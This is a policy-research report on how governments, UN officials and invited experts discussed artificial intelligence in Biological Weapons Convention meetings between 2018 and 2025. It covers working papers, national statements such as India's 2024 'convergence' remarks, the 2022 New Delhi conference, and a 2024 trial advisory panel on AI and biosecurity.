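In 2019 the United States moved from discussing particular technologies to discussing methods for judging them. In a working paper, it recommended assessing risk by weight of evidence, because otherwise "one can envision an almost limitless list of bad things that might happen". It described three sets of criteria that governments could use, including the National Academies framework that Imperiale had presented in 2018.

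A framework that Jonathan Tucker, a weapons specialist, published in 2012 would suit software best. It first assesses a technology's risk, based on how accessible the technology is, how easily someone could misuse it, how much harm would follow and how soon. It then assesses the technology's "governability", or how far rules of various kinds could reduce that risk. Governability depends partly on whether the technology is a tangible thing or mainly information, and on how mature it is, how fast it is developing and how far it has spread between countries. A biological design tool would be mainly information, but the US paper does not apply the framework to one, or to any other software.

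The paper uses the word "convergence" three times, first for the merging of biological tools with "advances in other fields" and then twice as a criterion for judging a technology. It does not name those fields, so the word alone does not show that the paper is referring to AI. The United Kingdom's WP.6 also concerned risk assessment. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, British officials proposed that the meeting explore whether the available frameworks applied.

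Mackby reported a presentation on AI malware that summer, but it is unclear whether a US official or an American guest gave it. The US delegation submitted its paper almost three weeks before the expert meeting on science, at which Pauwels spoke about AI. The paper contains nothing about AI malware, and the delegation spoke about risk assessment when presenting it. This makes a guest speaker somewhat more likely, but not certain, since officials can give talks on subjects their government has not written about.

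US officials were also wary of hype. They gave the example of biological manufacturing, where early enthusiasm led to large investments in chemicals and fuels between 2006 and 2012 that had not met expectations. They wanted a technology's benefits to be assessed as carefully as its risks, and noted that methods for assessing benefits were less developed. Given this caution, they might well have waited for evidence before writing about AI, although the paper gives no reason for leaving it out.

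### The papers of 2021 and 2022

The only paper identified from the 2021 meeting, BWC/MSP/2020/MX.2/WP.7, is also about procedure. It concerns a science advisory process, which fits the meeting's main subject, and is cited in the notes to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). It is unclear whether any of the 2021 papers mentions AI.

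For the Ninth Review Conference, UNODA (2022) lists every working paper by title. None of the 65 titles contains any of the seven search terms. About nine of the papers concern science and technology:

- Five are about how to organise scientific advice, from Switzerland (WP.10), Russia (WP.14), Canada and Germany (WP.20), Japan (WP.44) and North Macedonia (WP.65).
- In WP.53, Azerbaijan proposed wording on behalf of the non-aligned states, covering science along with the programme of meetings and the secretariat.
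- WP.61, from China and Pakistan with two co-sponsors, promotes a set of guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct.
- WP.9, from the United Kingdom, and WP.31, from Iran, are about scientific advances themselves.

British officials wrote WP.9 about how advances had affected the response to COVID-19 and what that meant for Article VII, under which states help a party endangered by a breach of the Convention. The title of Iran's paper refers to advances in biology and the "urgent need to maximize their availability to developing countries". Titles are weak evidence of what papers leave out, since a paper on the pandemic could easily mention machine learning when discussing how to track outbreaks or find drugs.

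Governments could also describe new science that year outside working papers. A CBW Events catalogue of UK documents lists a separate 12-page report on science and technology, dated 23 September 2022. The Implementation Support Unit published a background paper on new developments, which was to draw on states' submissions. If a government wrote about AI before the conference, the subject would fit better in a national report of this kind than in a paper on advisory committees. The UK report came out two months before ChatGPT, so any discussion of language models in it would have been early.

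### The Working Group papers

States again submitted papers about the science itself in August 2023, at the Working Group's second session. Delegates referred most often to WP.4 from the United States, WP.8 from the United Kingdom and WP.12 from Iran, according to Guthrie's *Working Group discussions on scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (BWPP, 2023). The discussion around these papers included AI, which participants cited more than any other advance from outside the life sciences. Guthrie did not say which paper or delegation made which point, so it is unclear from his report whether any of the three discusses AI. Based on his account, they are the best candidates for the first substantial treatment of AI by a state.

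The table lists the papers since 2022 that are the best starting points for further searching. Their titles, or their descriptions in meeting reports, suggest that they deal with scientific developments and not only with the design of an advisory body.

| State | Date | Document symbol | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November–December 2022 | BWC/CONF.IX/WP.9 | Scientific advances and the response to COVID-19 |
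| Iran | November–December 2022 | BWC/CONF.IX/WP.31 | Making advances in biology available to developing countries |
| United States | August 2023 | BWC/WG/2/WP.4 | Scientific and technological developments |
| United Kingdom | 7 August 2023 | BWC/WG/2/WP.8 | Examples of relevant advances |
| Iran | August 2023 | BWC/WG/2/WP.12 | Scientific developments, and cooperation under Article X |
| United Kingdom | 19 August 2024 | BWC/WG/4/WP.6 | Examples of advances "worthy of review" |
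| European Union | December 2024 | BWC/WG/5/WP.17 | Science and technology |

The two British lists, of eight and seven pages, look especially promising. In both, officials set out to give examples of advances that matter for the Convention, and by August 2023 it would have been surprising for such a list to omit AI. Comparing the two would show whether Britain began to cover language models in the year between them. In CBW Events' *Assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII* (2024), Guthrie wrote that such lists are limited because identifying a development is not enough unless someone also works out its implications. He used AI as his example because some of its implications were already apparent and more were likely to emerge. He was giving his own view there, not summarizing the British paper.

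The only Working Group paper in the full-text search is from the third session, in December 2023. The United States began the paper by calling on states to examine how technology had changed and what the biological threats "of today and tomorrow look like". The paper's 31 paragraphs do not mention AI.

Most of that paper is about compliance. US officials argued that routine inspections could not show whether a state was obeying the treaty. They estimated that tens of thousands of facilities worldwide had relevant equipment, pathogens or skills, and that a future organisation could visit very few of them each year. At those sites, inspectors would struggle to tell peaceful work from weapons work. A cheating state could also leave its weapons laboratory off the list, since such work may need only a small, ordinary-looking space.

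The officials proposed a "toolbox" for cases in which one state had credible evidence against another. It could include investigations of alleged attacks, procedures for raising concerns about a particular facility, and technical help on site. The officials described a problem of too many sites and too few inspectors, but their toolbox did not include software that searches data for suspicious patterns. The United States made AI part of its answer to this problem only in 2025. This report therefore does not give the 2023 paper the verification label or any other.

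The paper has one substantive paragraph on science, in which the United States "fully supports" setting up a review mechanism soon and suggests that a larger organisation could absorb it later. Other governments also focused on the mechanism. In August 2023, according to BWPP (2023), delegates had referred most often to papers on it by the United Kingdom (WP.9), Russia (WP.16) and Iran (WP.19).

States then submitted fewer science papers. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) mentions many from the second session but only one each from the fourth and fifth, by the United Kingdom and the European Union. Governments may have remained interested in new technology despite the decline. By then they had a draft mechanism to negotiate, and the facilitators, rather than individual states, were writing most of its text.

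UNODA's list for the December 2024 Meeting of States Parties includes written versions of speeches by Algeria, Indonesia, Thailand, Russia and the United States, each with a working paper number. Some of these general statements may mention AI, but including them in a count of "working papers on AI" would exaggerate how much technical work governments had done.

The search for this report found neither the first working paper to name language models nor any science paper for the 2025 sessions. It covered the full texts of the three US papers, the titles of all 65 papers from 2022, and partial lists of titles from other meetings.

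### Misuse and access

The papers show two ways of reasoning about new biology, which states could later apply to AI. American officials started from what a malicious person might do. In 2018 they argued that governments should harmonise their rules on gene synthesis because it had spread to companies in many countries while checks on customers remained uneven. In their 2023 paper they added that preventing terrorism should be "of central concern to all States Parties", and called for limits on access to dangerous organisms, secure laboratories, oversight of research, and stronger export controls on dual-use equipment.

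Iran based its position on the promise in Article X. Mackby reported that at the 2018 meeting, Iran and other countries shared the concern about gene editing but said that developing countries should not be deprived of the technology and its benefits. The title of Iran's 2022 paper extends this demand to biology in general. In an August 2025 review of papers from the 2023 session, Guthrie listed Iran's WP.12 under both science and cooperation, but listed the American and British papers on scientific developments only under science. In its statement to the Meeting of States Parties in December 2025, Iran still called access to science an inseparable part of disarmament.

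According to CBW Events, the argument lasts partly because governments seeking economic development have few officials and little money to spare for a treaty, and access to peaceful technology largely justifies the expense. Most Western governments have put more weight on security. Many others take a position between the two and regard help with disease control as worthwhile whatever the Convention requires.

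States disagree about export controls. In 2018 the United States cited the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate their export controls on materials useful for chemical and biological weapons, as an example of successful harmonisation. A state that considers the refusal of an export licence a breach of Article X would see the group as part of the problem. Cuba has gone further than most, calling the US economic blockade itself a violation of Article X in papers to the 2022 Review Conference and the 2024 Meeting of States Parties.

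Both sides discuss risks and benefits. The 2018 US paper describes crops that need less fertiliser, treatments for inherited blood disorders and insulin from engineered microbes, and the 2019 paper has a section on weighing benefits. These passages consider whether a technology does enough good to justify its risks. They do not receive the access label, however many benefits they list, because they do not address Iran's concern, which is who gets to use the technology. States outside the West were also concerned about misuse, and in 2018 China and Pakistan jointly proposed a model code of conduct for biological scientists.

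Working papers also give an uneven picture of which states care about a technology. Mackby noted that only a limited number of delegations in 2018, among them Australia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, had the advanced expertise to submit papers and give presentations. Papers on AI would also require expertise in a second field. A health ministry with a few biologists might have strong views on access to protein design software but nobody to write a paper about it, so its views would be more likely to appear in a speech.

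## What states said at the 2022 Review Conference and in the Working Group

The search covered nine national statements in full, eight by India and one by the United Kingdom, along with Richard Guthrie's daily reports on parts of the same meetings. Only one of the nine statements, given by India on 22 August 2024, mentions artificial intelligence (AI). Guthrie reported that speakers had also raised AI a year earlier, but he did not identify them. Nine statements are far too few to show that other states were silent on AI, since delegations made more than ninety in the first two days of the 2022 Review Conference alone.

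### The general debate of November 2022

The Ninth Review Conference opened on 28 November 2022 with a two-day general debate, in which delegations read out prepared positions on any part of the Convention. According to the speaker lists in CBW Events' *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), 85 of the 184 states parties gave national statements. Egypt, which had signed the Convention but not ratified it, also spoke. Another eight statements came from groups, including the non-aligned states, the European Union (EU), the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Baltic states. Russia spoke for two groups as well as for itself.

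Nobody disputed that science was moving quickly. Guthrie found that almost every speaker who discussed science explicitly supported some form of regular, systematic review, though they differed on how to organise it. Some also wanted the Implementation Support Unit to hire a science officer. Iran had a different emphasis, saying that any review "should have tangible results for developing states". This wording sets a condition for a review rather than rejecting one, and a review that only listed new dangers would presumably not meet it.

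Guthrie's account of the debate does not mention AI, and neither do his reports on the rest of the conference's first week. He summarised the speeches by theme and gave science about a paragraph, so he could easily have left out a sentence on AI from one or two speeches. But he did note new subjects, such as gender issues, which delegates had hardly mentioned at the 2016 conference and which were now prominent. He would probably have noted AI too if a large share of the speakers had discussed it. Its absence from his reports is fair evidence that AI was not a major theme, but almost no evidence of what any individual state said.

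The search covered only one speech from the debate in full, the British one. Stephen Lillie, in *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention*, told delegates on 29 November that rapid advances offered great benefits for peaceful research but might also increase the threat from people wanting to misuse biotechnology. He asked for a "systematic and structured" review process. He did not name AI or any other technology, so none of the six framings applies. British officials may still have considered AI in their separate science report that September.

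Lillie was more interested in what he called "the main offer on the table", a plan by Canada and the Netherlands for a temporary group of experts to look for ways to strengthen the Convention, possibly including verification. Positions on verification had shifted since the last conference. CBW Events reported that the United States used the term "verification measures" positively for the first time in many Review Conferences, and that several Western states called for formal compliance measures after years of saying little. Guthrie did not report anyone connecting verification with AI.

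Much of the debate was about the war in Ukraine. Russia interrupted Ukraine's statement with four points of order, each time claiming that the subject was outside the Convention's scope. The president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, let Ukraine continue. Many governments also used part of their speeches to call Russia's allegations about Ukrainian laboratories groundless, which left less time to discuss new technology.

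### The Working Group in 2023

States gave science more time in the Working Group than they had in the expert meetings. They set aside three days of the August 2023 session for scientific and technological developments and a fourth for the proposed review mechanism, compared with two days a year at MX2.

Guthrie reported that AI came up in this debate more than any other advance from outside the life sciences. AI is not as prominent in any earlier account in the records searched. Guthrie did not name the speakers, who may have included people not speaking for governments. The chair, Flávio Damico of Brazil, had planned panels for each topic and intended to let observers speak after the states.

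Guthrie's account also has too little detail to show how the speakers framed AI. When he placed AI outside the life sciences, he was sorting technologies by field. His description would fit whether the speakers were talking about AI merging with biology, models that design proteins, or chatbots.

Guthrie had mentioned AI himself before the debate. The remark about AI's emerging implications in his 2024 preview had already appeared in his preview for the BioWeapons Prevention Project on 3 August 2023. He used it again in August 2025, changing AI's "tremendous advances" to "significant" ones. A keyword search therefore finds AI in his reports for all three years, but he wrote these passages as background, and they are not evidence that any delegation raised the subject.

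The search found only one national statement from August 2023, and it came before the science debate. In *Statement delivered by Mr. M.M. Ramchandra*, Ramchandra (2023), a director in India's National Security Council Secretariat, set out India's position on cooperation under Article X but did not mention AI.

The next session, in December 2023, had no item on science. States allotted three of its five days to compliance and verification, one to confidence-building, and one to institutional and financial matters. A delegate who wanted to raise AI would have had most reason to present it as a way to check compliance. The search covered no speeches from this session, so it is unclear whether anyone did.

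### India's statement of August 2024

The fourth session had a single day for science, Thursday 22 August 2024. India (2024) told the meeting that biological threats had grown because sophisticated tools had become affordable and sequencing and synthesis cost much less. It said the "convergence of biosciences with emerging technologies", such as "artificial intelligence, additive manufacturing [3D printing], and robotics", had made biological applications "easier, cheaper, faster, and more accessible".

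India clearly used the convergence framing, since it named AI as one of three fields merging with biology and used the word "convergence". No other label fits. India called the technology "more accessible", but only to describe how far it had spread, without asking anyone to share it or objecting to controls. It also said that the new technologies offered ways of "furthering the Convention's aims", which could include verification but could equally mean better vaccines.

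India then argued that the new developments brought opportunities but were also moving faster than existing rules and institutions could manage. It said states had no structured way of carrying out the scientific review that Article XII requires, so they needed an advisory process. India used AI to support one premise of this argument and asked for nothing that concerned AI alone, such as limits on certain models or a study of the risks.

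India wanted the advisory body to be a hybrid, with one group open to every state party and a smaller one with members from all regions. The smaller group would produce "assessments", a term India preferred because it could cover findings, recommendations and commentary. It would reach decisions as the scientific board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons does, and the larger group could comment on the results. India also wanted the body to be independent and properly funded, and to consider threats from non-state actors.

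This emphasis was typical of the session. Guthrie had predicted in his preview for CBW Events that many of the discussions would focus on the proposed mechanism. The facilitators had circulated draft elements for it in June, with square brackets around the parts that states had not agreed on. India was responding to that draft, and a short list of new technologies is more useful for that purpose than a detailed account of any one of them.

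India's 2024 wording is close to that of the 2019 chair's summary, which grouped AI with biotechnology and cyber technologies. India's sentence has the same structure but lists 3D printing and robotics instead of cyber technologies. Indian officials listed AI under convergence in 2024, so they may well have done so in their 2021 presentation on "technology convergences". The 2024 statement is weak evidence of this, however, because AI became far better known in the three years between.

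### India on verification, December 2024

India made further statements at the fifth session in December 2024. India's *Statements/Interventions during the Fifth Session of BWC WG* (2024) contains four texts, on assistance after an attack, confidence-building, compliance and verification, and a future secretariat. None of them mentions AI. The text on assistance carries the heading of the fourth session and refers to a paper that France and India submitted at that session, so an Indian delegate probably read it out in August.

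The text on verification would have been the natural place to mention AI. India said that "groundbreaking developments in biosciences and biotechnology" had changed the threats since the last negotiations 25 years earlier, and it asked the other delegations six questions. One was how scientific advances had "created opportunities and challenges for verification". Another was whether inspectors should rely on context and qualitative analysis, given the difficulty of accounting for biological material. India also wanted more work on whether anyone could tell a natural outbreak from a deliberate one with certainty.

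Software that finds patterns in large amounts of data might help with some of these problems, but India did not suggest it. India asked only that states identify and use whatever opportunities new science offered. In the statements searched, India mentioned AI when arguing for a scientific advisory body but not when discussing verification. These texts may be incomplete. The one on a secretariat is a numbered list of short points that reads like speaking notes, and the speaker could have added to it.

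### The August 2025 session

The Working Group returned to science on 13 and 14 August 2025, but the discussion finished early. According to CBW Events' *Scientific and technological (S&T) developments* (2025), no delegation wanted to say anything more by lunchtime on the second day. Many delegates had left to help their colleagues at UN negotiations on a plastics treaty in the same building. Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil had succeeded Damico as chair in 2024. In the automatic transcript of the afternoon, UN's *8th Meeting, 6th Session of the Working Group* (2025), he notes that the topic seems to be exhausted and moves on to confidence-building.

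Guthrie did not name any state or group as raising AI in this debate. South Africa spoke for the African Group, and China spoke for itself, Brazil and Pakistan. Uganda had already covered science in a statement for the non-aligned states on 12 August. UNODA (2025) lists the subject of the Chinese statement as the Tianjin guidelines, which are principles for scientists' codes of conduct. The search did not cover the texts of these group statements, any of which could mention AI.

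Some paragraphs of the "rolling text", a working draft that Meyer had circulated for delegations in the Working Group to discuss, referred to specific technologies. Some delegates argued that the text should be "technology-agnostic", because states meant the wording to end up in the decision of a Review Conference or a special conference, and science would move on in the meantime. CBW Events added a note in support, saying that many analysts think the Convention has lasted because it does not list the technologies it controls.

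By the same reasoning, a government could be very worried about AI and still want to leave it out of a decision that has to last for decades. But delegates made this argument about negotiated wording, and it is not a reason to avoid naming AI in their own speeches.

India spoke again on 19 August to introduce a working paper it had written with the United States. India said in its *Statement* (2025) that the "simple but urgent idea" behind the paper was that advances in science bring great benefits but also "lower the barriers for misuse". It said terrorist groups might now have greater access to biological knowledge and tools than ever before. India did not name AI, computers or software. People often say that chatbots increase such access, but it could also come from published papers, online courses or the spread of university training.

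On the same day, India (2025) made a separate statement on compliance and verification. It repeated that science created both opportunities and challenges for verification, and asked how future efforts could deal with terrorists. It did not mention AI either. India named AI in one of eight statements over two years, and a year later it made much the same argument about misuse without mentioning AI. Indian officials seem to have treated AI as a useful example of fast-moving technology, and not yet as a subject with its own policy.

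### UN officials, invited speakers and the chair

UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the Review Conference by video on 28 November 2022. According to CBW Events, he asked states to "give teeth" to the Convention's accountability provisions so that nobody could exploit scientific advances for hostile purposes. He also urged them to update their thinking on verification to fit current threats and to provide more money and staff.

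Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, spoke next and told delegates that no topic should be excluded from discussion. Global Issues' *‘Critical opportunity’ to protect against biological warfare, countries hear* (2022) adds that she called for "the promotion of emerging technologies for good". This phrase might refer to AI, but it might also refer to gene editing, so it does not count as a mention of AI.

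In a video message to the Working Group in August 2023, Nakamitsu spoke about the lessons of COVID-19 and reminded delegates that the Secretary-General's policy paper, *New Agenda for Peace*, recommended more work to identify "emerging and evolving biological risks". Michael Ryan of the World Health Organization then described the negotiations on a pandemic treaty. Guthrie's summary for the BioWeapons Prevention Project does not record either of them mentioning AI. Two years later, Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand and former head of the UN Development Programme, opened the August 2025 session with a short video. She too spoke about the pandemic, and about the Convention's lack of verification, money and technical staff.

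A search of Guthrie's summaries of these speeches, which run to a few sentences each, and part of the Global Issues article found no remark about AI by a UN official. Several UN and international bodies also spoke in November 2022, before a dispute over whether observers could make oral statements cut the session short. One was the UN Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries, which helps the poorest states obtain technology and would have had good reason to discuss access to AI. Guthrie listed it as a speaker but did not report what it said.

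Meyer, the chair of the Working Group, raised AI when he opened the August 2026 session. He referred to recent reports that people had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He said that "the convergence of AI and biology is creating new security challenges", according to CBW Events. His remarks fit the convergence framing and also the design tool framing, which none of the nine national statements fits. He was speaking as chair and not for Brazil, so his remarks don't establish a Brazilian position on AI.

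### Easier misuse and unequal access

In speeches, as in the working papers, states disagreed over whether to stress misuse or access. This dispute is the best guide to how governments would disagree about AI. States that stress misuse argue that if biological work needs less money and skill, more people can attempt an attack, so states should tighten their own rules. India listed such rules when it presented its joint paper with the United States in 2025: secure laboratories, monitoring of high-risk agents, oversight of research that people could misuse, and systems for reporting incidents.

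All of these measures apply to laboratories and the people who work in them, and India mentioned none for software companies. That omission is reasonable if the barriers are falling mainly because equipment and DNA synthesis have become cheaper. If AI is also lowering them, laboratory rules would still help, because an attacker has to make the agent somewhere, but they would not cover the AI tool the attacker used for advice.

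The other side bases its argument on Article X. Delegates have long disagreed over whether sanctions and refused export licences breach that article. In 2023 the BioWeapons Prevention Project reported that more delegations denied a breach than claimed one. Delegates raised the disagreement again in August 2025, "without really moving the debate forward", Guthrie wrote in CBW Events.

Iran's demand for tangible results fits with the access argument. A state could also apply that argument to AI. If the Convention's scientists identified protein design models as a danger, exporting countries might restrict them, and researchers in poorer countries would lose tools for developing vaccines. But a search of the nine national statements and the daily reports found no speech making this argument about AI. The evidence for a divide over AI itself, as opposed to biotechnology, is therefore indirect.

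The two sides also describe the spread of technology differently. India treated "more accessible" tools as part of the threat, while a government that has trouble importing laboratory equipment may doubt that they are accessible at all. Both can be right, since a graduate student in a rich country may be able to order DNA in an afternoon, while a public health laboratory elsewhere waits months for a licence under rules that do little to stop the student.

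India made both arguments. In August 2023, Ramchandra told the Working Group that states should not use Article III, which forbids helping anyone to acquire biological weapons, as a pretext for undermining cooperation. He added that "international cooperation should not be unregulated". He said a transfer should go ahead only if the recipient intends to use the item for something the Convention allows. He also supported a trust fund for cooperation and said that Article X could bring fair benefits to all, especially developing countries.

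India's statements over the next two years took the same approach, accepting controls as long as each state designed its own and they came with assistance. In 2024, India wanted the scientific body to consider terrorism but also to be open to every state party. In 2025, it called the measures in its joint paper "guidance or options" that each country should adapt to its own laws, and said that countries with more experience and resources could help the others.

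Judging a transfer by its purpose works reasonably well for a fermenter, because the seller knows the buyer and can ask what the fermenter is for. It would be harder for an AI model that anyone can download, because the developer might never learn who had it and one user could have several purposes. India did not discuss this problem in any of its eight statements, but it never proposed controls on AI and so had no particular reason to.

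Lillie balanced the two concerns differently. Like supporters of the access argument, he valued international cooperation for peaceful uses, calling it "a vital aspect of this Convention" that states should strengthen. But the threat to Article X that he described was disinformation, and he did not mention their concerns about export licences and sanctions.

In the August 2025 debate, delegations most concerned with security wanted a science review to identify new threats, while those most concerned with development stressed the benefits for cooperation. Neither side criticised the other, which CBW Events considered significant. Some speakers linked the two concerns by arguing that promoting responsible innovation would support the right to peaceful uses under Article X. The draft measures on science also helped because they dealt with matters such as codes of conduct, guidelines and ways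 of looking ahead, which are easier to agree on than whether to grant a particular licence.

The argument over access extended to the proposed scientific body. Delegates had not settled how to choose the smaller group of experts, and many pointed out the limits of using the Convention's own regional groups. CBW Events also reported a question about whether the experts would still be independent if the regular budget did not pay for their travel. A country that could not send an expert would have less influence over which technologies the body examined, and less chance to explain what it would lose if other countries restricted them.

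### Language models

A search of the available records found no statement naming language models, chatbots or frontier models. The search covered the nine national statements and Guthrie's reports on the first week of the 2022 conference, the first part and the science debate of the August 2023 session, the run-up to the science debate of August 2024, and most of the August 2025 session. Without a first use of any of these terms, there is no way to tell whether later speakers adopted them.

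The 2022 general debate is not a fair test of states' interest in AI, because national statements ended on 29 November, the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A well-briefed delegate could have mentioned language models, which already existed, but few people outside the field had used one.

The Working Group's science debate in August 2023 is a better test, because the public had been using chatbots for more than eight months by then. AI came up often, and some speakers very likely had chatbots in mind, but Guthrie reported only that they cited AI. Someone may therefore have mentioned language models for the first time in a BWC meeting during this debate, but Guthrie's account would not show it.

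In India's 2024 statement, made almost 21 months after the release of ChatGPT, officials still grouped AI with robotics and 3D printing, much as a speaker might have done in 2019. In this case, discussion of language models had not replaced the older talk of converging technologies, but one sentence from one government can't show whether the same was true of others.

### The count by state and regional group

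The Convention's three regional groups (Western, Eastern and Non-Aligned) date from the Cold War. Russia left the Eastern Group at the 2022 Review Conference, after another member blocked its nominations for conference posts, and declared itself a group of one.

| Regional group | States whose statements the search covered | Statements | Statements naming AI | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Aligned | India | 8 | 1 | Convergence |
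| Western | United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | None |
| Eastern | None | 0 | Not known | Not known |
| Russia, as a group of one | None | 0 | Not known | Not known |

India is prominent in the table mainly because its UN mission publishes its speeches on a website that anyone can search. A government that talked about AI at every session but left its texts among the meeting documents would not appear. The figures therefore do not show that one statement in nine mentions AI, or that non-aligned states were more interested in it than Western ones.

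Group statements are also hard to count. When Uganda speaks for the non-aligned states, a mention of AI could count as one statement or as the view of more than a hundred governments, and either figure would mislead. The EU speaks for 27 countries but attends as an observer. The BioWeapons Prevention Project reported that in August 2023 the EU had to wait more than two hours to read a single statement because Russia objected to an observer speaking before states had spoken. The fairest method is to list groups separately and not attribute their statements to individual members.

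The main gaps are as follows:

- **November 2022:** the national statements of 84 of the 85 states parties that spoke, and the eight group statements. The search covered only a passage of the EU's statement, about peaceful uses and the pandemic. A recording with a log of speakers exists for the afternoon of 29 November, as UNOG's *BWC Ninth Review Conference* (2022) shows.
- **August 2023:** every statement in the science debate, where participants cited AI most often. This is the most important gap.
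- **December 2023:** all oral statements.
- **August 2024:** all statements except India's, and Guthrie's report on the science debate.
- **December 2024:** all statements except India's, and Guthrie's reports on the session.
- **August 2025:** every statement in the science debate, including two by the Netherlands and one by Qatar that UNODA lists by title. Its list marks the Qatari text as Arabic, so a search for English terms would miss it.

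UN services have produced automatic transcripts of both the Review Conference and the Working Group, which could fill some of these gaps but contain mistakes. For example, the UN transcript for 14 August 2025 gives the name of Daniel Feakes, the head of the Implementation Support Unit, as "Daniel Fix". The software may also mistranscribe an abbreviation such as "AI", so anyone who finds no mention of it in a transcript should check the recording before concluding that a delegation did not raise it.

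## Expert briefings, side events and a trial advisory panel on AI

In February 2024, 38 specialists from 32 countries took part in a simulation in Trieste, Italy, to discuss what artificial intelligence might mean for the Convention. States had given them no mandate, but they discussed language models, protein design software and unequal access to AI in more detail than any government did in the working papers and speeches searched. Most of the other experts who discussed AI around the Convention between 2022 and 2025 did so at conferences and lunchtime events, although Eleonore Pauwels had spoken in the formal meeting in 2019 at the chair's invitation.

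### New Delhi and the joint statement of 2022

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) held a science conference in New Delhi on 11 and 12 October 2022, almost seven weeks before the Ninth Review Conference. India's foreign ministry and a local defence research institute helped organise it, and the European Union paid for it. According to UNODA's *Technical experts and scientists convene in India for multistakeholder discussions* (2022), the governments that sent experts included North Macedonia, the Philippines, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

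AI shared a 90-minute session with "cyber-biosecurity", which includes protecting biological laboratories and data from computer attacks. The two were paired because researchers were collecting far more biological data, which AI could analyse, while attacks on high-containment laboratories were rising, according to the announcement, BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Biological Weapon Convention* (2022). Speakers were to discuss the effects on "drug discovery and design", among other things. This phrase, which came from the secretariat rather than a state, connects AI with designing molecules, so it gets the design tool label, apparently for the first time in the records searched.

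The session itself may have had less to do with AI. The agenda, *Advancements in Science and Technology* (Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses, 2022), lists four talks, only one of which has AI in its title. Janine Medina of the Biohacking Village gave that talk, on AI and the future of biological and cyber warfare. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, spoke about predicting risk from DNA constructs. The other two talks were about cyber risks and about designing against crime.

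The organisers wanted the conference to inform the Review Conference, but UNODA dates the conference report 31 August 2023, eight months after the Review Conference ended. By then the Working Group had just finished the session at which participants cited AI so often. The summary on the report's web page, UNODA's *Scientific and Technological Developments* (2023), mentions "digitalization" but not AI.

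The *Joint NGO Statement* (2022) to the Review Conference did not name AI either. Research centres at Georgetown, Johns Hopkins and Hamburg universities prepared it with individual experts, on behalf of 17 organisations and 87 people. Its closest reference to AI was a request that states cover "computer and information sciences" in model science policies, because biologists increasingly depend on these fields. The passage is labelled as convergence because it calls computing one of several "convergent domains", but it does not count as a mention of AI.

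People who knew about AI helped to prepare the statement, including Felix Moronta-Barrios, who was due to chair the AI session in New Delhi, and Mariam Elgabry, one of the session's speakers. The statement had to cover five priority areas, from national laws to the secretariat's funding, so it had little room for any one technology.

### The trial panel and its members

By 2023 most states seemed to favour a "hybrid" science advisory mechanism, in which an open body would discuss a topic before a smaller panel studied it. The InterAcademy Partnership and the US National Academies decided to try this out. They had a fairly specific design to copy in a North Macedonian paper, which many delegations were citing as a basis for the mechanism (BWPP, 2023). They chose AI as the test topic because attention to machine learning had surged that year. The procedural report *Proof of Concept Meeting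 on a BWC Scientific Advisory Body* (InterAcademy Partnership, 2024) describes their reasons and methods.

The open body met online on 14 November 2023. More than 75 experts from 40 countries took part, according to InterAcademy Partnership's *Towards a Scientific Advisory Body for the Biological Weapons Convention*. They attended either a morning or an afternoon session, to accommodate different time zones. Kavita Berger of the US National Academies introduced the biotechnology at both. Tshilidzi Marwala, an AI engineer who heads the United Nations University, covered AI in the morning, and Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham covered it in the afternoon. The agenda, InterAcademy Partnership's *Virtual Meeting on a Scientific Advisory Body* (2023), allowed 35 minutes each for AI's benefits, its risks, and deciding what to ask the smaller panel.

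The organisers held the online meeting mainly for this last step, because they wanted the larger group to narrow the subject. The titles suggest that the group broadened it. In November the subject was AI's benefits and risks for "global biosecurity", whereas the Trieste panel had to consider international cooperation as well as biosecurity.

For Trieste, the organisers looked for experts in national academies, in their own networks and among people referred by states parties. They put scientific credentials ahead of nationality but also balanced the group by gender, career stage and region, using the UN's five regional groups instead of the Convention's three. Participants wore name tags without a country to show that they spoke for themselves. Another 20 people observed online.

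Peter McGrath, the InterAcademy Partnership's coordinator, chaired the panel. The Partnership's draft agenda lists one of the four vice-chairs, Peter Ahabwe of Uganda, as the Working Group's "Friend of the Chair" on science, a facilitator who helps the group's chair with that topic in the real negotiations. Kayhan Azadmanesh of the Pasteur Institute of Iran served as a rapporteur, and Jonathan Forman of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States played the part of science adviser, although their governments often clash in Geneva.

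### The briefings and the breakout groups

The panel's work on 27 and 28 February 2024 began with three briefings, which are summarised in the InterAcademy Partnership's technical report, *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024). Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg described the Convention's rules and the questions AI raises for them, including verification and tracing the source of an attack. He considered the new European and American rules on AI unspecific and found few elsewhere.

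Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria reminded the panel that AI had existed for decades. He showed how South Africans were using it to spot crop pests in photographs and to combine data from different public health sources. Wheeler described what language models, biological design tools and automated laboratories could and could not do. She warned that tools built without experts in a scientific field could be of little use to its researchers.

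Participants then split into two groups, which discussed the same four questions: how AI could help or harm biotechnology and international cooperation, and how it could help or harm security. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. The record therefore contains many arguments but does not show who held which view.

### Findings on language models and design software

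Participants considered language models and biological design tools highly relevant to the Convention. Wheeler had explained that AI tools could collect technical information, put it into plain language for non-experts, and help with programming and planning experiments. Participants also discussed the weaknesses of AI models, which could state falsehoods without any sign of which answers were wrong and could not reason their way to new research questions.

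These judgements concerned the models of early 2024, and participants expected some of the limits to ease. In June 2025, a speaker at a meeting of the chemical weapons organisation reported that false output had become less of a problem. Another said that the best systems had outperformed people on doctorate-level science questions in 2024.

The most specific warning was about protein design. Participants said AI-enabled protein design and synthesis had "immediate relevance", because the methods that produce a new drug might also produce a highly toxic protein, or even a prion (an infectious protein that makes other proteins misfold). But they thought that design tools searched too narrow a range of possibilities and did not yet scale up to anything as complex as a virus.

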